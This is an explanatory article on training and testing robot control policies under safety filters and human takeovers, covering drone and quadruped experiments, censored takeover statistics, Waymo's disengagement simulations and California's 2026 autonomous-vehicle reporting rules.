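In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break the limits. The return measures tracking, with a maximum of 250. Chattering occurs when the policy keeps pushing against a limit and the filter keeps pushing back, and a high rate of change in the motor commands is a sign of it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained five policies for each setting and tested them from 100 safe starting points:

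| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change with filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
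| All three changes, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The policy in the first row lost 21.9 points when the filter was added. Part of that loss came from staying inside the limits, but a policy trained behind the filter with α = 1 scored 214.1 under the same limits, so at least 13.9 of the lost points were avoidable. Training without the filter but with a simple penalty for violations recovered most of those 13.9 points. The remaining 3.8-point advantage of training behind the filter is small compared with the spread of about 14 points between test flights.

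The clearer gains are fewer violations and less flying. Violations nearly disappeared during training, and the few that remained occurred because the limits were deliberately softened so that the filter could always find a solution. With α = 1, the learner passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than ordinary training without penalties. But each step took five times as long to compute, so reaching that return in a simulator took about twice as long. The filter would still be worthwhile on a physical drone, where flying time matters more than computing time.

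Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then trained policies in a more detailed simulator and tested them on the real drone with the filter on. They flew each setting five times, and the maximum return was 375. The policy trained without a filter or penalty scored 263.5, and the one with a penalty of 1 per violation scored 311.7. With all three changes and α = 1, the return was 316.1, but the commands changed 39% faster than under the violation penalty. With α = 10, they changed only 7% faster, but the return fell to 305.5. No setting was best at both tracking and smoothness. The training violations (6.3% of steps with α = 1 and 47.7% without a filter or penalty) also happened in simulation, so the experiment doesn't show a filter protecting a real drone while it learns.

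### Learned filters on legged robots

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same learned filter during training and deployment for a much harder task. Two four-legged robots play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained the filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policies with the filter in place. They also extended the theorem to games, showing that if both filters are perfect and neither player can gain by changing its policy with the filters in place, then neither can gain by switching to any other safe policy.

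They trained four kinds of policy without the filter, using penalties, limits on violations or an early end to the run, and then added the filter for testing. In the symmetric game, adding the filter raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. The policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games, compared with 56.0% for the best of the others.

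In a second game, one robot attacks and the other defends, and adding the filter only after training hurt performance more. The policy whose training runs ended early when it failed won 68.1% of games without the filter and 46.0% with it, and it avoided violations in about 69% of games either way. The policies trained behind the filter won 77.5% and avoided violations in 87.9%. Wu and colleagues explain that a policy trained without the filter keeps proposing actions that trigger it. The policies also differed in how they learned about safety, so the filter may not account for the whole gap. The results don't include a policy trained behind the filter and tested without it.

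Even with the filter on throughout, one game in ten in the symmetric simulation had a violation. Against a human opponent, a real robot using the filter scored in seven of ten attacks and had two violations. The best policy trained without the filter also played without it, and it scored in five of ten attacks and had four violations. Ten attacks each are too few to show which policy is better.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train the filter and the task policy at the same time. On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that must avoid a person while walking, their method had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward that a policy earned without a filter. They apply the theorem by Oh and colleagues but point out that it gives no guarantee for a learned filter, which only approximates a perfect one. The filter also changes during training, so the task policy trains on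 a decision process that is fixed only within each update.

Zhang and colleagues' method deals with two gaps described above. If no action is safe, the filter chooses the one with the least predicted harm, so a humanoid that is pushed hard falls away from the person. As the policy improves, dangerous states become rare in new runs, and the filter could forget them. The method therefore keeps old dangerous runs for training the filter, but trains the task policy only on current runs.

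### How policies come to depend on a filter

A policy trained behind a filter gains nothing by learning a skill that the filter already supplies. In the drone experiments, the policy trained with α = 1 had the best return with the filter, 214.1, but its return fell to 31.2 without it. The return of the policy trained with α = 0.1 fell to 11.2 without the filter. These are averages over many flights, and the standard deviation of 44.8 for α = 1 means that a few flights went much better than the rest.

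A stronger penalty largely removed this dependence on the filter. With α = 10, the average return was 210.7 with or without the filter, though the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50 when the filter was off, so some flights still went badly. With α = 100, the standard deviation without the filter was only 19, but the penalty lowered the return by 11.7 points compared with α = 1. Even these policies broke the limits in some flights without the filter. The return doesn't count violations, so a policy can track the path well and still be unsafe.

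A policy can also depend on a safety filter in a less obvious way, by waiting longer between actions. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the policy chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one. With the override and its penalty switched off, the average wait on a cart that balances a pole fell from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds, and the system strayed further from its target. Since the experiment removed the override and the penalty together, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

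*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a drifting car whose filter made heavy corrections early in training and fewer later on. Such a decline is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that a policy can do without the filter, because the few corrections that remain may be the ones that prevent a crash.

*CBF-RL* (2025) likewise warns that a policy may never learn a constraint if a filter only corrects its actions. Its method combines the filter with a reward for safe behaviour during training. The paper reports that a humanoid trained this way to climb stairs kept its safe behaviour when it ran without the filter.

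### Gradual withdrawal

Engineers can also phase the filter out before training ends, so that the last runs reflect the states the learner reaches on its own. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues mention earlier methods that did this, but didn't try it themselves because they meant to keep the filter.

One way to withdraw the filter is to let it ignore a growing share of dangerous proposals. In the earlier lane-keeping example, the car enters the danger zone about 200 times in 10,000 steps at the centre of the lane. If the filter ignores one visit in ten, the policy must handle 20 visits without help, and if it crashes in half of them, it will crash ten times. Suppose a correction penalty has first reduced the visits to 20. The policy then handles two without help and crashes once, but it also gets only two chances to learn what to do there. Withdrawing the filter after the policy has learned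 to avoid danger therefore causes fewer crashes but supplies less of the missing data, because the policy enters the danger zone less often.

Another way is to widen the limit in stages. A filter that steps in at 0.5 metres from the lane centre could later wait until 0.7 and then 0.9 metres. The learner practises in each new strip while the filter keeps it out of the next. This works as long as the filter can still stop the car when it steps in at the new limit. The learner gets no practice beyond the last limit until the filter is off.

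### Training under a changing set of interventions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) assume that the safeguards won't be available after training. Their example is a motion-capture laboratory, whose cameras can prevent collisions only inside the room. An automatic teacher builds a curriculum by choosing a sequence from several interventions. Each intervention consists of a set of trigger states and a rule for where to put the learner when it enters one of those states.

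The learner maximises its reward subject to two limits. The expected number of trigger states it enters per run may be at most τ, and its probability of failing despite the teacher may be at most κ′. Turchetta and colleagues prove that a policy within these limits fails with probability at most τ + κ′ without the teacher. As in the coupling argument, the run is the same with or without the teacher until the learner first enters a trigger state. If the learner fails without the teacher, it has either entered a trigger state, which happens with probability at most τ, or failed without entering one, which happens with probability at most κ′.

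This result covers the policy alone, which the theorem by Oh and colleagues does not. But it gives no guarantee about reward, because a policy that rarely triggers the teacher may have to avoid the best route. The safety guarantee also depends on the limits, and with τ = 0.1 it allows one failure in ten runs even if the teacher never fails.

Turchetta and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a grid of 100 squares on which the learner has to reach a goal without falling into the water, although one move in five slips sideways. Two soft interventions put the learner back where it was one step earlier. A hard one returned it to the start. The teacher tried out curricula on 30 learners, then used the best one on ten new learners. All results come from tests without the teacher:

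| Training | Success alone | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 76.8% | 3,076 |
| Soft, close to the water | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft, further from the water | 82.7% | 0 |
| Hard only | 0% | 0 |
| Optimised curriculum | 96.0% | 0 |

The soft interventions let the learners find the goal, but their progress then levelled off because mistakes had such mild consequences. Under the hard intervention alone, the learners never explored far enough to reach the goal. The optimised curriculum started with a soft intervention and then switched to the hard one, which is closer to the real consequences of a mistake.

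In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the optimised curriculum made training much safer but did not make the finished policy safer. Training with the curriculum led to 1.7 failures on average, compared with 1,251 without interventions. Success rates in the tests were similar, at 89.2% with the curriculum and 88.5% without interventions. The spacecraft crashed in 9.5% of test landings after training with the curriculum and in 7.3% after training without interventions.

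These failure counts leave out the training needed to find a good curriculum. On Frozen Lake, the 30 earlier learners took 3.3 million steps in total, and the teacher evaluated each one by running its finished policy without protection. That is easy in a simulator, but for a physical robot, engineers would have to find the curriculum in simulation and hope that it transfers. The Lunar Lander curriculum did transfer to learners with noisier sensors or a smaller network, but those changes are much smaller than moving from simulation to a physical robot.

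### Reasons for keeping or removing the filter

If the filter can run wherever the robot works, the evidence favours keeping it. The policy then encounters the states it trained on, and in the drone tests no training method kept the drones within the limits without the filter. Turchetta and colleagues note that a safety controller practical enough for everyday use would probably be part of the robot anyway.

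Some filters rely on tracking equipment installed where the robot trains, so they can't be used elsewhere. The filter on the real Crazyflie took the drone's position from a motion-capture system. Wu and colleagues located their robot with two base stations at the corners of the field and trackers on both the robot and its human opponent. To work outside such a space, a robot needs either a filter that uses its onboard sensors or a policy that can do without a filter. If engineers switch to a filter with different sensors, they also need to train the policy with the new filter running.

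Computing time is a weaker reason to remove the filter. In simulation, the drone's filter and the other changes added roughly 9 milliseconds to each training step, nearly half of the 20 milliseconds between commands. But a learned filter can take much less computing time. The one by Wu and colleagues ran alongside the policy on the robot's own small computer, 50 times a second.

Over-caution is a better reason to remove the filter, because a filter that blocks harmless actions limits the robot for as long as it stays in use. Removing it may still be the wrong remedy if the engineers can make it more accurate and continue training with the improved version.

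A filter can also fail while the robot is at work, so a policy's dependence on it matters even if engineers never plan to remove it. Suppose the filter's software stops for one second, or 50 commands. If the policy needs an override on 0.2% of steps, spread evenly, the chance that it needs one during that second is 9.5%. At one override per 100,000 steps, the chance is 0.05%. The drone policy with α = 10 lost 3.4 points of return with the filter on, less than 2%, and on average it kept tracking the path with the filter off. It didn't reliably stay within the limits, but a drone that can still fly for a few seconds may have time to land.

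## Testing a policy that was trained under protection

The drone experiments showed that a policy can fly well with a filter and badly without it. Engineers who plan to remove a safeguard, or who expect it to fail occasionally, therefore need to know how the policy performs without it. Most of the figures they collect during training come from protected runs and don't measure this.

### Why good results under protection can mislead

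A low training loss means only that the policy's outputs closely match the labels for states in the training data. As the lane-keeping example showed, neither this loss nor the loss on held-out protected runs measures how the policy would act in states where it never had control.

The takeover rate depends on how often the policy gets into trouble and how readily the supervisor steps in. Suppose a car comes close to the kerb ten times per 100 km, and the supervisor takes over nine of those times. Months later, the supervisor is used to the car and takes over only four times in ten. The rate has fallen by more than half with no change in the policy. It would have fallen about as far if the supervisor's habits had stayed the same and the car had come close to the kerb only four or five times per 100 km.

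A falling takeover rate can mean that the car drives better or that its supervisors have become more tolerant. To tell which, engineers can count how often the car crosses a fixed line that it reaches well before anyone would normally react, so that the count doesn't depend on the supervisor's patience. They can also log where each takeover happens, because a more tolerant supervisor lets the car get closer to the kerb, or show supervisors the same old recordings every few months and ask when they would step in. All these comparisons need similar roads and weather, since easier conditions also lower the takeover rate.

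A high success rate in protected runs overstates the policy's ability because it includes the supervisor's work. In Liu and colleagues' data, takeovers raised the success rate to 100%. Leaving out the runs with takeovers makes the rate even weaker evidence of the policy's ability, because it removes the runs in which the policy had the most trouble.

### Takeovers as censored outcomes

Statisticians call an outcome censored when observation stops before it occurs, as when a patient leaves a medical trial early. A takeover censors a run because nobody sees what the policy would have done next. Standard methods for censored data assume that patients who leave are no more likely to fall ill than similar patients who stay. That assumption doesn't hold for takeovers, because the supervisor steps in when failure looks likely.

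When a supervisor can take over during a test, the results give only a range for the policy's success rate on its own. Suppose a policy completes 200 protected runs, with a takeover in 12 of them and success without one in the other 188. Those 188 runs would have gone the same way without the supervisor, because nobody overrode the policy. The policy's success rate on its own is therefore between 94% (188/200), if it would have failed in all 12 runs with a takeover, and 100%, if it would have recovered in all of them.

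This range describes only the 200 runs. Another 200 would produce a different number of takeovers, even with the same policy, supervisor and road. With 12 takeovers in 200 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the takeover rate is about 3% to 10%, so the worst case for unprotected success falls from 94% to about 90%, while the best case remains 100%. The interval is calculated as if the runs were independent. If all 200 took place on one sunny afternoon, the uncertainty about other days is larger.

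More protected runs reduce only the sampling error. With 120 takeovers in 2,000 runs, the range is about 93% to 100%, and if the takeover rate stays at 6%, more data of this kind cannot raise the lower end above 94%. The difference between 94% and 100% matters in use because, at twelve runs an hour, a policy that succeeds in 94% of runs fails at least once in about half of all hours.

Narrowing the range requires evidence about the 12 interrupted runs. If s is the policy's chance of success from the states in which the supervisor took over, then

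success alone = 0.94 + 0.06 s.

If engineers can recreate those 12 states safely and the policy succeeds from nine of them, the estimated overall success rate is 98.5%. With 12 trials, s, the success rate from those states, could be between about 43% and 95%. This puts the overall success rate between 96.6% and 99.7%, before accounting for uncertainty about the takeover rate.

In a simulator, engineers can avoid the censoring by running an automatic gate without letting it act. Li and colleagues tested the Reward-DAgger gate this way. For each of four simulated tasks, they recorded 200 runs by the learner alone and used 150 to compare gates. They scored each gate by averaging the share of failed runs on which it called for help and the share of successful runs on which it didn't. At its best setting, their gate scored at least 0.96 on every task.

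Suppose a gate catches 96% of failing runs and also interrupts 4% of the runs that would have succeeded. If the policy alone fails in 2% of runs, then over 200 runs the gate catches nearly all of the roughly four failures and raises about eight false alarms. That makes about 12 takeovers, as in the example, even though the policy alone succeeds 98% of the time. This calculation is valid only if the gate's error rates stay the same, and a new policy may fail in ways the gate detects less well.

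### Four tests in order of risk

The following tests start with existing data and end with the policy driving alone:

1. Measure the policy's error separately near the gate's boundary.
2. Replay the takeovers in simulation with the learner left in control.
3. Start physical runs from disturbed positions, at low speed or with soft obstacles.
4. Withdraw the protection in stages, with stopping rules set beforehand.

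Each test risks more damage than the one before it, so it makes sense to repair any fault before moving on.

The first test requires only the log and an expert's labels. Engineers can take 10,000 held-out steps and count how often the policy's steering differs from the expert's by more than 2 degrees. If the rate is 1% on the 9,400 steps far from the boundary, 4% on the 450 steps nearer to it and 20% on the 150 closest steps, the average is only 1.4%. The rise towards the boundary suggests that the policy may err even more often in the states beyond it. Engineers should count errors that steer the car towards the boundary separately, because an equal error in the other direction steers it back.

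This test can miss everything that happens after the gate acts. The policy may also disagree with the expert and still succeed by recovering another way. The 150 steps may come from only a handful of approaches to the boundary, in which case the 20% is much less certain than it would be with 150 independent steps. If the expert is human, the steps before the takeover may have no labels.

### Replaying the takeovers

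In a replay, the simulator starts from the recorded situation and the learner keeps driving past the point where the expert took over. Starting a few seconds earlier helps test the simulator, because the simulated learner should then reproduce the robot's recorded approach. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust what the simulator predicts afterwards. Engineers can also check the simulator by replaying runs without a takeover, whose real outcomes they know.

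*DRARL* (2025) describes such a collection for road vehicles. It sorts 2,843 takeovers from test drives in Beijing and Guangzhou into four classes and rebuilds representative cases in CARLA, a driving simulator. For one class, a cyclist or pedestrian rushing across the road, it uses 100 cases with different positions and speeds. These variants test a policy more broadly than replaying a single recorded path would. Engineers who also train on these cases need to keep others aside for testing.

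A replay set contains only situations in which somebody took over. It leaves out dangers the supervisor overlooked and situations that no protected run reached. The simulator also adds errors, especially if a neural network generates the scenes. *WM-Cov* (2026) reports a stress test of ways to choose test cases from a pool that includes artefacts, which are scenes produced by simulation faults. When artefacts made up 10% of the pool, choosing by risk alone selected an average of 67 valid scenes and 26 artefacts. At 25%, it selected 37 valid scenes and 54 artefacts. A simulated car that suddenly appears in the road looks very dangerous, so engineers who study only the most alarming replays may change the policy to handle events that can't happen.

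Simulated tests can also stop early. In another experiment in *WM-Cov*, 56 of 360 requested runs produced only part of the intended evidence, and this happened more often in longer runs. Dropping those runs would censor the test data a second time, so the results should include the number of incomplete runs.

### Starting from disturbed positions

The third test starts the physical robot in positions that the safeguard used to keep it from reaching. The engineers might place a car 80 centimetres from the lane centre, pointing slightly outwards, with foam blocks in place of the kerb. They can take realistic starting positions from the recorded takeovers and add others slightly beyond the gate's boundary. They should report the share of successful recoveries separately. Filos and colleagues did something similar in simulation with a driving benchmark that gives separate scores for recognising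 an unfamiliar scene, recovering in it, and adapting after expert feedback.

Low speed protects the car but also makes the task easier. A car that needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s needs 0.4 metres from 2 m/s. A delay of 0.2 seconds adds 2 metres at the higher speed and 0.4 metres at the lower. In the same bend, the sideways force is 25 times as large at the higher speed, so a slow test may never make the tyres slip. Foam blocks may also look different from a kerb in the policy's camera images.

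The engineers choose the starting positions, but the policy might reach the same place with a different speed or heading. A policy that uses several consecutive images would also have seen the car drift before it got there. To reproduce this, another controller can drive the car into the disturbed state and hand control to the policy while the car is moving.

### Withdrawing protection in stages

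For the last test, engineers might start on an empty track, move to quiet roads with a supervisor who takes over only to prevent a collision, and finally remove the supervisor. In the middle stage, each takeover still hides what the policy would have done next. Counting every takeover as a failure gives a cautious estimate of the failure rate, provided the supervisor doesn't begin to tolerate riskier driving.

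The stopping rule should specify how many runs a stage requires and which events end the stage. Suppose the engineers want evidence that the policy fails in fewer than 1% of runs. At a failure rate of exactly 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 4.9%. They could therefore require 300 successes in a row and stop at the first failure. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs would pass this test 74% of the time.

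The rule becomes less reliable if the engineers make a small change after each failure and start again. Even if the changes have no effect and the failure rate stays at 1%, the policy has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. The engineers should therefore also decide beforehand how many attempts to allow. Where a single failure could injure someone, the rule has to end the test at an earlier warning sign, such as a car coming within 30 centimetres of the kerb.

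A policy can pass a test without its safeguards and still fail in rare cases. One that fails on average once in every 100 runs could complete 300 without a failure, and those runs cover only the places, weather and software of the test. A later change to the policy may also bring back a fault that didn't appear in the test.

### How Waymo simulated what the safety driver prevented

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads have faced censored outcomes on a large scale. A safety driver, trained to watch the car and take over, prevents many of the collisions that would show how the system performs alone. The industry calls any switch out of automated driving a disengagement, and a takeover is one kind.

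Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the robotaxi company Waymo estimated what the cars would have done otherwise. The data cover 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with a safety driver in 2019, and 65,000 miles without one between January 2019 and September 2020. For each disengagement, Waymo proceeded as follows:

1. It started a simulation from the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement, and gave the recorded sensor data to the software version that had been driving.
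2. It checked whether the simulated car overlapped the recorded position of any other road user.
3. If so, it replaced that road user's recorded path with the output of a model of how people try to avoid collisions, which includes a response time and limits on braking and swerving.
4. If the two still touched, it estimated the likely injuries from the object hit and the speed and angle of the impact.

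The third step prevents false collisions. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross. The safety driver takes over and resumes speed, so the vehicle behind doesn't brake. In the simulation, the car slows down and the recorded vehicle behind drives through it, although a real driver would probably have braked. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) uses the simpler approach, in which the other vehicle follows a fixed path whatever the automated car does.

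More than 99.9% of Waymo's disengagements led to no simulated contact. The remaining cases and the real contacts add up to 47 events:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning paths | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Two of the 29 were real contacts after a takeover that, according to the simulation, would have been somewhat worse without it.

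The table shows how much a safety driver changes the record. Among the actual contacts, the main problem was other vehicles hitting the car from behind, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. Nearly all the collisions between crossing or turning vehicles appear only in the simulations, because the safety driver prevented them. Five of the eight events severe enough to set off an airbag were also simulated. Other road users broke a rule or made a mistake in nearly all 47 events, including those eight, but the policy still has to cope with such mistakes when it drives alone.

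The result depends heavily on the simulator. If 27 or more simulated contacts make up less than 0.1% of the disengagements, there were more than 27,000 disengagements. If the simulation wrongly judged one in a thousand of them harmless, correcting that error would add at least 27 contacts and nearly double the simulated total. Schwall and colleagues note that some simulated collisions might never have happened, and that a distracted driver could have caused a collision where the simulation showed none. Their model gives each road user a single response, although they suggest that a range of responses with probabilities would be better.

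Some cases also required a judgement about the person involved. In one, a vehicle came towards the Waymo car on the wrong side of the road at night. The analysts assumed its driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have swerved, so the simulation ended with the vehicle hitting the stationary Waymo car at 29 mph. If they had assumed the driver would swerve in time, the table would have lost one of its most severe events.

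No actual or simulated event reached the two highest of the four injury classes. Even if every simulation is accurate, zero such events in 6.1 million miles is compatible with a true rate of about one every 2 million miles. Schwall and colleagues say that the mileage is too small to draw conclusions about severe collisions, and that Waymo also relies on closed-course tests and other simulations.

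The results mainly describe Waymo's 2019 software. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo's later framework sets acceptance criteria for the system's architecture, driving behaviour and operation in service. The framework also assesses the credibility of the supporting evidence, and it applies throughout the system's life. Those categories alone don't determine how much weight a simulated takeover receives.

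### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing automated vehicles to report every year how often safety drivers took control. Readers commonly divide the miles driven by the number of these disengagements and treat the result as a safety score. Claims Journal (2020) reported 13,219 miles per disengagement for Waymo in 2019 and 12,221 for Cruise.

In the same year, Waymo's cars around Phoenix disengaged at least once every 226 miles on average, if the count above is right. Both the roads and the definitions of a disengagement were different. Schwall and colleagues counted every exit from automated driving. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, companies counted only exits that followed a detected failure or were needed for safe operation. Each company had to decide what qualified, according to The Robot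 Report.

A large change within one company is also hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and took this as a bad sign for a planned robotaxi. With 103 disengagements in the first year and 244 in the second, chance can't explain the fall. But a worse system, harder routes or more cautious safety drivers could each have produced these totals.

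*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a release by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, covers more than 9 million test miles up to November 2025. It states that the testing reports are not designed for comparing companies. The reports leave out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and all driving under a deployment permit, so a company's vehicles are no longer counted once they move from testing into service. The reports show how much each company tested on public roads and under which conditions its drivers took over, but not what would have happened if the drivers hadn't.

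### What the rules of 2026 changed

California adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that end disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety and mixed precautionary takeovers with real failures.

Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies must report monthly each time a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. This requirement begins 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be 26 August 2026 if they took effect on adoption. Companies must report these failures "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict the likely outcome, so they can't omit a failure because a simulation had a favourable result.

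The new reports include the time, place and cause of each failure, and separate reports give the miles driven. This should make repeated faults easier to find. But companies no longer have to report a precautionary takeover if nothing malfunctioned, even if the car would have crashed a second later. They must still judge whether a poor decision by a learned policy counts as a malfunction, particularly when all the hardware and software ran as designed.

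Companies must also report hard braking by the automated system on roads with a limit of at least 35 mph. An event counts if the car loses at least 3 m/s while braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. This measure has a fixed threshold and also covers cars without a safety driver. The data are still censored when a driver is on board, because no event is counted if the driver takes over before the system brakes.

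The rules also require companies to withdraw the safety driver in stages, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A light vehicle must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before the company can apply for commercial deployment. For heavy vehicles, each stage is 500,000 miles. If a given type of crash never occurs in 50,000 miles, its true rate could still be as high as one in about 17,000 miles. Testing over that distance can expose a common fault but provides little evidence about rare severe crashes. Companies must therefore also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

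After an incident, the DMV can reduce a company's test fleet, area or hours, or require a safety driver again. The law firm Covington, in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), notes that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk" and that the California Teamsters union has vowed to challenge the rules in court. The rules set a minimum mileage for each stage, but the DMV decides how many failures should end it.
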